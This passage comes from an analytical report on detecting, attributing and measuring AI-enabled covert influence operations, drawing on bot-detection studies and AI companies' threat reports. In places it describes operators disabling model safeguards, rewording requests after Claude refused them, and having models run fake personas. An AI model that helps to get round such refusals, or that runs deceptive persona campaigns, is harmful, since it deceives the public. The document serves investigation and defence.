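Participants who liked and followed more bots were better at naming them. La Gatta and colleagues take this as a sign that active engagement builds skill, but if contact with bots had taught people to recognise them, scores should also have risen over the five days, and they did not. A simpler explanation is that people who hardly used the site met few bots and had little chance to report any.

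### Why the subgroup results are fragile

The paper's most quotable findings concern who is good at this. It measures success by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Group | People | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 or over | 25 | 0.57 |
| Under 35 | 61 | 0.34 |
| Native English speakers | 49 | 0.52 |
| Other participants | 37 | 0.15 |
| Bachelor's degree or less | 14 | 0.54 |
| Master's degree or more | 72 | 0.07 |

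All three differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, while gender and use of Twitter or Reddit made no significant difference. One of the groups in the education comparison had only 14 people, so two or three people who were unusually keen to report could have produced that result.

The scores also aren't consistent with simple averages over the same 86 people, which would give the same overall mean for every split. The split by education implies a mean of about 0.15, and the split by gender implies about 0.45. The scores probably pool the reports within each group in some way, which would let a few people who submitted many reports determine a group's result.

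The sample was also unusual, since 84% of the 225 recruits were men, 71% were aged 25 to 34 and 97% reported a bachelor's or master's degree. The language result is the most plausible of the three, because the campaigns were in English and about American policy, but it may reflect familiarity with the subjects more than with the language. These results don't justify choosing moderators by age or education.

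### Classifiers, and people combined with classifiers

La Gatta and colleagues then compared the participants' weighted reports with several classifiers. Some were trained only on older public datasets, while others were trained further on some of the labelled accounts from the experiment and tested on the rest.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, weighted reports | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
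| BotBuster, trained on older data | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| RFS, trained on data from 2011 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Llama 70B, not trained on the experiment | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 70B, trained on the experiment | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Several classifiers combined | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Classifiers and people combined | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

The third row shows that a useless classifier can get a higher F1 score than people. That version of RFS labelled every account a bot, and it scored well because about half of the accounts in the test were bots.

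The classifiers trained only on older data did little better than guessing, and older data is all that most investigators would have when facing a new operation. Training on data from the experiment helped a great deal, but to do the same in practice, an investigator would need a large set of correctly labelled accounts from the campaign they are trying to find.

La Gatta and colleagues conclude that combining human reports with classifiers works better than using either alone. This is plausible, but the gain is small. The published precision, recall and accuracy fit a test set of 80 bots and 86 people. On that set, the combined classifiers caught 54 bots and wrongly flagged 11 people. Adding the human reports reduced the number of people wrongly flagged to 8 but didn't catch any more bots.

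The paper reports a higher F1 score, 0.80, for another combination, Meta Voting, but the precision of 0.741 and recall of 0.746 printed beside it give 0.74. Averaging over several rounds of testing can't explain the gap, because it could only make the score lower than 0.74. Without the 0.80, Meta Voting is no better than the best single classifier.

People and classifiers also agreed on only about half of the accounts, roughly what chance would produce. La Gatta and colleagues infer that people and classifiers detect different bots. That may be right, but a classifier that is close to guessing would also produce agreement this low.

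User reports can still be useful for retraining classifiers. When the researchers retrained classifiers each day on reported accounts, one model's F1 score on the fourth day was 20% higher than without retraining. The same model had got worse on the second and third days, when it had fewer reports to learn from.

These bots posted, liked and followed, but their software had no option to reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence about bots that adapt their behaviour and much weaker evidence about personas that hold conversations.

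### What a flag means when few accounts are fake

Half of the accounts in that test were bots, but only 1% of the accounts in the port debate are personas. Because personas are so rare there, the classifier from the port example, which catches 90% of personas and wrongly flags 5% of honest accounts, flags 585 accounts, of which only 15% are personas.

The same result follows from odds, which make it easier to add evidence:

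odds after the test = odds before the test × (recall / false-positive rate).

The false-positive rate is the share of honest accounts that the test wrongly flags. Before the test, the odds that an account is a persona are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by the share of personas flagged divided by the false-positive rate, which is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The odds become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. A flag is real evidence, but it takes much more than a factor of 18 to overcome odds of 1 to 99.

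La Gatta and colleagues' best combination does worse by this measure. It caught 68% of bots and wrongly flagged 8 of 86 people, or 9%. At those rates it would flag about 68 personas and 920 honest accounts in the port debate, so its precision would fall from 87% to about 7% with no change to the method.

As with traces of coordination, a second test helps most if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose the investigator runs a second test with the same recall and false-positive rate on the 585 flagged accounts.

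| Evidence against the account | Personas | Honest accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both tests, with independent mistakes | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| Both tests, if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 81 | 248 | 25% |

The last row describes a realistic danger. If an immigrant dockworker uses a chatbot to polish his English, a text classifier might give him a high score, another user might report him and the investigator might find his messages suspicious, all for the same reason. User reports can also influence one another, since one public accusation may prompt others. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit community that judges whether media are AI-generated, raises the same concern about treating a crowd's comments as independent judgements.

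To reach 90% precision in one step while catching 90 personas, a test could wrongly flag only 10 of the 9,900 genuine accounts, or 0.1%. Proving that a test is that accurate requires trying it on thousands of genuine accounts. Even if it made no mistakes on 86 people, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 3.5%, enough to wrongly flag about 345 of the 9,900.

It is usually more practical to look for coordination first and judge single accounts afterwards, because a classifier's flag is more reliable in a group where personas are common. If a search for shared targets has already produced a cluster in which half of the accounts are personas, an account in it that the same classifier flags has a 95% chance of being a persona.

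### What a judgement about one account can support

A classifier's flag or a few user reports can justify reading an account's history, moving it up a queue or asking the platform to check its records. At 20 minutes each, reading the 585 flagged accounts would take 195 hours, compared with 3,333 hours for all 10,000.

Such a flag can't justify publicly naming or removing the account, because most of the accounts affected would belong to real people. Saying instead that an account "shows signs of AI use" doesn't help much, since readers will take this as an accusation of deception.

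Some evidence about a single account is much stronger. A profile photo stolen from someone who confirms the theft, or a work history that the port authority's records rule out, can establish that the identity is false regardless of base rates. A published refusal message is good evidence that a model wrote at least that post, unless the user was quoting it. Each supports only a narrow claim. The stolen photo doesn't show that software runs the account, and the refusal message doesn't show that the person behind it is lying about anything.

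A single account also can't show coordination, which involves at least two accounts. It may show replies in context, and a long enough record might suggest that its messages change in response to its engagement figures, but it will rarely reveal who pays for them. For example, a retired crane driver who turns out not to exist could be one of 100 personas run for a construction company, or the invention of a local resident acting alone.

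## Tracing the operator and establishing how much runs without people

To find out who invented the retired crane driver, an investigator needs records beyond his posts. Several parties hold such records, and each sees a different part of an operation.

### Who holds which evidence

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Social media platform | Logins, devices and payments | The instructions behind a post |
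| AI company | Prompts, answers, memory files and software the operator is building | What happens to a message after it leaves the model |
| Outside researchers | Public posts, domain registrations, hosting and reused photos | Logins, payments and prompts |

A platform can connect accounts whose posts have little in common. PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, reports that Meta removed an Iran-linked network of 294 Instagram accounts in March 2026. The network's personas included an American political scientist, a women's rights activist and an Albanian satirical cartoonist. A search for shared wording or targets could easily miss the connection between those three, but the platform could find it in login records if someone had used the same phone for all of them.

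An AI company may see an operation before the operation publishes anything, and may see details that nobody would put in a public post. In one of the nine cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found a master file that gave Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. The mission was to "dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally", and the file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work.

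Anthropic can't see what happens to text after it leaves Claude, so it relies on public traces and other companies' data to learn whether anyone posted it. Tips from outsiders also prompted two of the nine investigations. A research project on Russia's Wagner Group sent one about a radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI sent one that led to the Kenyan tweets.

An AI company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that looked like the work of a marketing company and made videos with other companies' tools. Many of the requests a company does see are ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts translating a text, modifying code and creating a website in a "gray zone", because anyone could make such requests, including an operator.

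Public evidence, which anyone can check without seeing the operator's prompts, can fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" in Israel. OpenAI then checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Another article called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, the institute also listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it.

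Outsiders can also build on a company's investigation. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, reports that the research group CfA followed up an OpenAI case about a commentator called "Dr Manuel Godsin". CfA matched his profile photos to an apparently real man in St Petersburg who did not have Godsin's supposed qualifications. The match is good evidence that Godsin is invented, but it doesn't show that the man in the photos took part, since operators often steal photos.

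When an operator runs an open-weight model privately, no AI company can provide evidence of how it was used, so investigators depend on the platform, public traces and sometimes a leak. This skews the published record, because operations that used Claude or ChatGPT come with detailed evidence of what people asked the model to do, while operations on private machines could be more autonomous and still leave much less to examine.

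### From 70 news sites to a French advertising agency

The operation that Anthropic calls GTG-54002 is a useful example of a trace because its links vary so much in strength. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for actors it observes abusing AI.)

The trace starts with near-identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda, which the network's sites published within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025. Honest newspapers also print the same agency story within minutes of each other, so the match was only a reason to ask who ran the sites.

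Investigators could answer part of that question from the hosting. Someone in France had registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and about 70 sites ran behind a single deployment belonging to one account. A shared deployment is much stronger evidence of a common operator than a shared hosting company, since a large host may have thousands of unrelated customers. Anthropic also published the deployment's identifier so that other companies can search for it.

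Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments that amplified the articles. Most of the commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025, around the time the sites appeared, and many used AI-generated profile photos. These signs are weak on their own, because honest people also joined in those months. They are stronger here because the accounts kept promoting sites that had a common owner and listed journalists who did not exist.

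Anthropic could then add what the operator had asked Claude to do. The operator asked for the same output format every time, with exact lengths and three or four links to other articles on the site. The operator also had Claude rewrite one source story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Two sites that disagree look independent to an outside reader, and only the prompts show that the same user ordered both versions.

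The last step is to identify the operator. Anthropic says it traced the user to LKM Company, the French advertising agency, but doesn't say which record connected them. Other people can check that the sites belong together, but they have to trust Anthropic about who ran them. Registration or payment details could well establish the connection, and there are good reasons not to publish those. A newspaper should still ask for the connecting record before repeating the company's name.

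Nobody has publicly identified the customers. Anthropic suspects that one or more of them had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, and points to 318 articles about Congo, but these are less than 4% of the at least 8,913 articles the network published. The followers are somewhat better evidence, because most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo. Even so, an investigator can learn more from this about the intended audience than about who paid.

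### How far attribution usually gets

Other investigations also tend to reach the operator, or at least the operator's country, and lose the trail before the sponsor.

| Operation | Operator | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| French network of news sites | LKM Company | Unknown |
| Malaysian election platform | BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a company in Istanbul | Unknown |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | One unnamed person in Gaibandha District | Unknown |
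| Cloned Telegram account of an Iranian activist | People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, including at least four staff of its political front's media outlets | Central direction likely but unverified |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | One unnamed person | Officials of the United Arab Emirates, with high confidence |
| International Burke Institute | Unnamed users, very likely in Russia | Unknown |

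The side that benefits from an influence operation is an obvious suspect, but it may not be responsible, because supporters sometimes act without consulting the party they favour. Every story in the Bangladeshi operation favoured the Awami League, a party now in opposition, yet Anthropic found no proof that the party had directed or funded it.

Evidence of who runs an operation is most convincing when it comes from different sources. The Iranian users in Anthropic's report concealed themselves with VPNs (services that disguise a user's location) and foreign phone numbers, but they told Claude where they worked. Their documents carried the footers of those institutions, and public sources confirmed some of their roles. Faking all of this to frame someone else would be difficult.

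OpenAI's *Operation “Sponsored Discontent”* (2025) describes users who were active during business hours in mainland China. The hours alone couldn't identify the country, because Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines are in the same time zone. But some of the websites that published the operation's articles also linked their supposed writer to a named Chinese company.

AI companies can sometimes connect operations that others have studied separately. OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025) describes five ChatGPT accounts whose tweets and articles appeared on outlets linked to two known Iranian operations. Two companies can also trace operations to the same organisation using different records. Anthropic linked the Central African radio operation to Politology, formerly part of the Wagner Group's influence work, and OpenAI later found signs of the same organisation behind a campaign in Latin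 America. Such findings support an attribution much better than two newspapers quoting the same official, provided neither company relied on the other's conclusion.

### Judging autonomy by listing six decisions

An investigator can ask whether a person or software made each decision in an operation, including opening accounts, choosing targets, writing messages, timing them, revising the approach and stopping. This is more informative than calling the whole operation "autonomous", as news reports often do.

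For each decision, the investigator records whether a person, a fixed program or an AI model was responsible, and what the evidence is. Fixed programs need their own category because a timer that publishes at nine every morning is automatic but makes no choices. The evidence could be an observation by someone with access to the records, a claim by the operator or a statement from an unnamed official. If there is no evidence, the investigator should record "unknown" and must not later treat that entry as "AI".

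Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes in unusual detail a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries.

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Opening accounts | Unknown, although Claude helped to create the personas | Anthropic's records |
| Choosing targets | People set each client's aims; Claude judged individual posts against them | Anthropic's records |
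| Writing | Claude | Anthropic's records |
| Timing | Claude, at least in part | Anthropic's records |
| Revising the approach | Unknown | None published |
| Stopping | Unknown | None published |

For each post, Claude decided whether a persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of genuine users, so Claude must have made a great many such decisions. But the operator chose the clients and the politics, and Anthropic describes the arrangement as semi-autonomous. The political narratives resembled those of state campaigns, though Anthropic did not confirm a link to any state.

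The service counts as adaptive, at the step for replies in context, because Claude responded to what other people had just written. Anthropic does not report that likes or views changed what the personas said later.

The Bangladeshi operation had even less day-to-day human involvement, but Anthropic reports no sign that it adapted. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program that requested fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The published totals of at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories imply about 100 batches. A second program scheduled the resulting videos on YouTube a month or more ahead.

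A video scheduled a month ahead can't respond to comments posted after it was made. The operator might still have read the comments before ordering the next batch, but Anthropic doesn't report whether this happened. An operation can therefore run almost unattended without being adaptive, and a persona can be highly adaptive because a staff member reads every reply.

### Signs that people are still at work

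The operators' paperwork is often the best sign of human labour, because staff who write progress reports have a boss to report to. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes China-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT to write and polish work reports. They also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. The requests for code show what the operators wanted to automate, but not whether the code worked or whether they used it.

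One of the Burke Institute operators kept asking for Russian-language summaries of the activity on a dozen Telegram channels, which also looks like reporting, though OpenAI does not say who read them. In the Kenyan case, Claude sometimes included a button for copying all 50 tweets, so a person probably still had to paste them somewhere. At the group that cloned the activist's Telegram account, a committee approved the agent's content, and correctors and managers also reviewed it.

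The timing of public posts is a poor guide to how much of an operation is automated, because a program can easily pause at night. The times when a user sends prompts to an AI company are more informative because an operator has less reason to disguise them, but a scheduled program can also run during office hours.

### The same checklist for other cases

| Operation | Decisions that a model made | Where this comes from | Adaptation to reactions |
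|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian election platform | How to reword news articles; otherwise unclear | Anthropic's records | Not shown |
| Iranian and Chinese campaigns | Opening accounts, writing and coordinating messages | Unnamed US officials and security researchers | Comments on other people's posts, but no reported revision |
| IntelEye's accounts | Running accounts that the company had bought | IntelEye | Comments on other people's posts, but no reported revision |
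| OpenAI's two cases from October 2026 | None reported | OpenAI's records | Not shown |
| GoLaxy's propaganda system | Unknown | Leaked company documents | Not shown |

None of these cases shows a persona changing its message because of its own engagement figures. This gap in the evidence matters most for the campaigns that used open-weight models, because nobody outside them could have seen prompts asking for such a change.

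### What the Malaysian platform's seller advertised

The Istanbul company marketed its product as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem", but Anthropic observed only about a thousand fake accounts on X, a fake news site, some fabricated dossiers and a YouTube channel with one video.

The operator used Claude to build a system that targeted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies using census and electoral data, along with the dashboards and the software behind the accounts. Anthropic writes that Claude helped to "engineer and run" the network. This doesn't establish which decisions Claude made once the accounts were active. Claude could have built the tool that posted automatically without choosing what it posted, so most of the checklist stays blank.

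The dashboards aren't conclusive either. One recorded millions of likes and views for posts about a senior official, but the numbers came from the seller's own software, and Anthropic could not verify them. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account, and a business that sells artificial views has little need to find out what real voters think.

The records are more useful as evidence of intent. Claude refused some requests after identifying a dossier as material for political defamation, and the operator then proposed milder wording. An outside researcher who found only the final version would not know what the operator had first asked for.

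### What unnamed officials said and what IntelEye admitted

The strongest claims of autonomy come from the New York Times investigation *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, September 2026). It reports that hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. Its sources are security researchers and US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. The officials said that in most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

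The officials could be right about every detail, since intelligence agencies may have intercepted messages or computer records that nobody else has. But readers can't inspect any such evidence, and the wording is consistent with a lot of human work. The word "autonomous" appears in the headline, but the phrase in the article is "minimal human interaction", which might mean that someone checks in once a week or approves each day's theme.

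IntelEye's claims are easier to assess because they come from a named person. Co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times, according to The Jerusalem Post, that the company bought 10,000 social media accounts and gave agents control of them, but that only about 1,000 worked. By the company's own telling, then, its agents did not open those accounts. The officials' description of agents handling every stage therefore doesn't fit this campaign, though it may fit the Iranian and Chinese ones.

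Sellek also said that the agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful. An operator selling its services would be unlikely to say that, and admitting that agents ran accounts in an election debate is awkward for the company. These admissions make the description of the automation fairly credible.

They don't settle whether the work was defensive research. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Netanyahu, which would fit a test, but the French network also took opposing sides, and it was a commercial operation. The seller of the Malaysian platform also presented its product as a defense against disinformation. Better evidence would include a research plan that predates the accounts, notice to the platforms, limits on how many real voters the agents could reach, and results that someone else could check. Even if IntelEye could produce all of this, the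 personas would still have deceived the people who talked to them.

Meta's August 2026 report supports part of the officials' description. According to The Jerusalem Post, the report describes AI as part of automated systems that "produce, adapt, and distribute content" with little human involvement. Meta called this a technically significant development, though it had not yet seen extensive use of agents at scale. Both statements can be true if only a few operators have built such systems. "Adapt" is ambiguous, since it could mean translating a post for another country without tracking anyone's reaction.

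### OpenAI's October cases were mostly run by people

OpenAI calls its two October 2026 cases Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. Both relied heavily on people.

The Russian operators behind Dark Clark mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the reports still gave investigators useful information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

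Operators have a reason to exaggerate when they write to their boss, though. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, writes that the operators impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Bot Mutiny is more careful about one such episode, saying only that the operators claimed to have used a fake email address in the name of an education authority. An investigator should ask the schools whether the message arrived and whether any event took place. There is outside confirmation that some of the operation's false stories spread. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that at least some spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

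Dark Clark also ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, apparently through an invented manager called Mia Clark. It recruited people in Latin America, who produced much of what the centre published. They seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing that they worked for Russians. An AI-text detector would not flag research written by people, and an investigator who phoned the staff would reach real people giving honest answers.

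The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operation used ChatGPT to improve drafts, help with pitches and produce batches of social media comments, but each outlet's editors decided whether to publish.

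OpenAI remarked that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". Of the operations OpenAI had disrupted, Dark Clark was the first it rated Category 5 for impact, so a case without autonomous agents can still be serious.

### What the GoLaxy documents can establish

GoLaxy is a Chinese technology company whose internal documents leaked to researchers at Vanderbilt University. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy appears to have turned to generative AI for influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. According to Lawfare's description of a podcast with two of the researchers, the documents concern a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas.

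If that system worked as described, it would have most of the parts an adaptive persona needs. Internal documents are better evidence than a brochure because the company didn't write them for the public. But some internal documents are proposals or sales plans, which may describe products that don't work yet. An investigator would want to match the documents to actual accounts, then check whether those accounts behaved as the system was supposed to.

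Lawfare mentions operations aimed at Hong Kong's 2020 protests and Taiwan's 2024 election. An opinion essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) connects GoLaxy's public AI platform to DeepSeek-R1, but that model came out in January 2025, a year after Taiwan voted. The Hong Kong protests took place before ChatGPT existed. GoLaxy could have used other models in Taiwan, but the connection to DeepSeek-R1 is not evidence of how the earlier operations were run.

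### Whether the number of fake accounts is growing

Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* reports no major increase in the number of fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X, though a rise might be expected if agents can open accounts by the thousand. The company trained classifiers to find such accounts in data from 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each country's total ranged between 5,000 and 11,000, and the accounts came to post half as much.

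The accounts did change in other ways. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts now use a median of six languages, up from two in 2024. Accounts on both sides post more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones go quiet for a long stretch each day, as a person does when asleep. Two Six Technologies concludes that operators are probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it, and that few use agents to create accounts. It found that operators reuse old accounts for new campaigns.

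Two Six Technologies sells this kind of analysis and offers its full report on request, so it has an interest in describing an opponent that clients can't spot on their own. Its claim of growing sophistication therefore deserves more caution than its account totals, which are less alarming than its customers might expect. The link to AI is also partly an inference, because slower posting might reflect a change in the platform's rules or in an operator's budget.

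A steady count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the classifiers' recall. The company reports an average precision of 86% and an average recall of 83%. If the classifiers flag 10,000 accounts at those rates, the true number is about

10,000 × 0.86 / 0.83 ≈ 10,400.

Now suppose that the personas become more lifelike and recall falls to 50%. If the classifiers still flag 10,000 accounts with the same precision, the true number is

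10,000 × 0.86 / 0.50 = 17,200.

The population would have grown by about two thirds while the published count stayed the same. There is no evidence that this has happened. But according to the company's own findings, the accounts are becoming less bot-like, so measuring recall separately for each year would help.

The count also overlaps very little with the campaigns reported in the Times. It covers one platform and two countries' narratives, so it would miss IntelEye's accounts and most pro-Iranian ones. A Chinese campaign with a thousand new accounts on X could go unnoticed within the normal variation between 5,000 and 11,000. The company's finding is decent evidence against a general flood of new Russian and Chinese accounts on X, but it doesn't contradict the officials' claim that a few operators have started using agents.

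Two Six Technologies also leaves out of its figures any accounts that post only about another country's politics and never mention China, Russia or Ukraine. If a Russian or Chinese operator ran the 100 port personas and had them post only about their own city, the figures would include none of them.

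## Measuring reach and persuasion

Even if an investigator proves that one company runs all 100 port personas, the city still doesn't know whether they changed anyone's mind.

### Output, engagement, reach and change

An operation's output is what it publishes, its engagement is the recorded reactions to that output, and its reach is the number of real people who saw it. None of these measures a change in what people believe or do. According to EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, different frameworks discuss impact under terms such as "effect" and "effectiveness", so two reports that both claim "impact" may have measured different quantities.

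| Quantity | Data needed | How fake engagement distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | All of the operation's accounts and posts | Comments that personas write only to boost one another count as extra posts |
| Engagement | Every reaction and the account behind it | Personas and purchased accounts supply the reactions |
| Reach among real people | View records for each user, which usually only the platform has | Automated views look like people, and fake likes can lead the ranking system to show a post to more real users |
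| Change in belief or behaviour | Measurements of people who saw the posts and of similar people who didn't | No direct distortion, because fake likes don't change survey answers |

If each port persona posts ten times and likes everything the other 99 post, the 1,000 posts will collect 99,000 likes before any resident has seen one. Subtracting the fake likes works only if the investigator has found all the fake accounts. If ten personas are still undetected, the 900 posts by the other 90 will keep 9,000 likes that seem to come from real residents.

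Change is harder to measure because it requires a comparison. SKEMA Publika's *Maps without destinations* (2026) argues that influence means a change in behaviour relative to what would probably have happened anyway, and that platform figures matter only as steps towards estimating that change. Suppose support for the port rises by five points among residents who saw the personas' posts and by four points among similar residents who didn't. The best estimate of the campaign's effect is one point, however many views it had.

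### The six categories of the Breakout Scale

Investigators can rarely make that comparison while an operation is still running. In *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo (2020) therefore proposed tracking whether a message spreads beyond the community where the operator planted it, which investigators can observe. He calls this a breakout. The table lists his six categories and the operations that Anthropic placed in each in its September 2026 report.

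| Category | Requirement | Nimmo's example | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | 15,000 Polish tweets that died out within hours | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | Breakout on one platform, or several platforms without breakout | A pro-Chinese spam network that got reactions only from its own accounts | French network of news sites, Malaysian election platform, cloned Telegram account |
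| Three | Breakouts on several platforms | The "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory before the press covered it | Iranian state institutions, Bangladeshi fake news, campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood |
| Four | Mainstream media pick up the message | A false story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly reported | Central African radio operation |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | A musician's false claim about a Syrian rescue group | None |
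| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Leaked Democratic Party emails that led senior officials to resign | None |

The scale avoids some problems with raw totals. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Facebook users could have seen the Internet Research Agency's content. Nimmo notes that this figure leaves out other platforms and doesn't show how often each person saw the content. The agency also posted over nine million tweets, but more of them were in Russian than in English.

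A high category indicates only potential impact. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told people attending one of them to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally, about 60 came to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo still puts the episode in Category Six, because an investigator who had found the invitation beforehand would have had to treat it as urgent. The scale is therefore better for deciding which operation to deal with first than for judging what an operation achieved.

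### What Anthropic's ratings can and can't support

Two of the Category Three ratings look too high, because Nimmo's definition puts operations on multiple platforms without a breakout in Category Two. Anthropic found the Bangladeshi videos on several platforms but no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the accounts that published them. For the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, it cites activity on several platforms but no breakout. The Iranian rating is also debatable, since the channels that spread the content already sympathised with its message.

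The Central African operation's rating is better supported, because local news outlets carried its material. Its main outlet was a radio station that the Wagner Group had created and funded, so broadcasting there was not a breakout. Anthropic gave no rating to the four accounts that produced content for Russian state media. The output it could match to published content ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast.

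Engagement in most of Anthropic's cases may have been low partly because Anthropic shut the operations down before they had found an audience. If a platform removes the port personas in their second week, their low view count doesn't show that they would have failed to find an audience by the tenth. This explanation fits the French network less well. It was already publishing in September 2025, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions from that December onwards, so it had at least eleven weeks to attract readers.

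The scale is also a poor measure of operations that don't seek a large audience. The group that cloned an activist's Telegram account is only in Category Two, but it analysed about 52,000 messages from private conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. That could be very dangerous for those people even if nobody else ever saw a post. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes adding measures of individual conversations and of how far personas become part of a community.

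### Exposure to the 2016 Russian campaign

The best evidence on whether a real covert campaign changed minds predates AI personas. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the 2016 election. They also collected the posts of every account those users followed, so they could compare users' answers before and after the Russian posts appeared in their feeds.

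About 1% of users, or 15 people in this sample, accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. An exposure is one delivery of a post to one user, so those 15 people may have seen only a small part of what the agency published. Schroeder and colleagues describe the result as 1% of users seeing 70% of the campaign's content, which is a different claim.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 32 million Americans could have seen at least one Russian post. Yet in the last month of the election campaign, the median user received none in a given week. The average was about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 posts from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who identified as strong Republicans received roughly nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents, so the posts mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

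Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on issues, how polarised they thought the candidates were, or their vote. Their central estimate was a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. They did not test turnout separately, but included abstention in a broader measure with switching candidates and voting for a third party.

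The top of that interval, 0.78 points, is about the same as Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, but the estimate applies only to Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. That increase among users would be about 0.16 points among all adults, if users voted at the same rate as everyone else and didn't influence non-users. A large effect through Twitter therefore looks very unlikely, though a tiny one remains possible.

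The study has other limits:

- It covers Twitter and not Facebook, Instagram or the hacking of Democratic Party emails.
- It counts posts that could have appeared in a feed, because the researchers couldn't tell which ones people read.
- Nobody assigned the exposure at random, so people who received many Russian posts may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their views.
- It can't capture indirect effects. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had succeeded.

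### How far one conversation moves people

Researchers can randomly assign people to talk with a model, though they can't randomly expose voters to a foreign campaign. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 76,977 British adults, who each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again.

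In the average condition, people who had a persuasive conversation moved 9.4 points further than a control group. Many people moving a little could produce that average, so it doesn't mean that 9.4% of them changed sides. The researchers also measured how much various changes to the model added to this effect.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Using a second model, trained on past conversations, to pick the most persuasive reply: open-weight models | 2.3 |
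| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different training by its developer | 3.5 |
| The best of eight persuasion strategies instead of a basic instruction | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |

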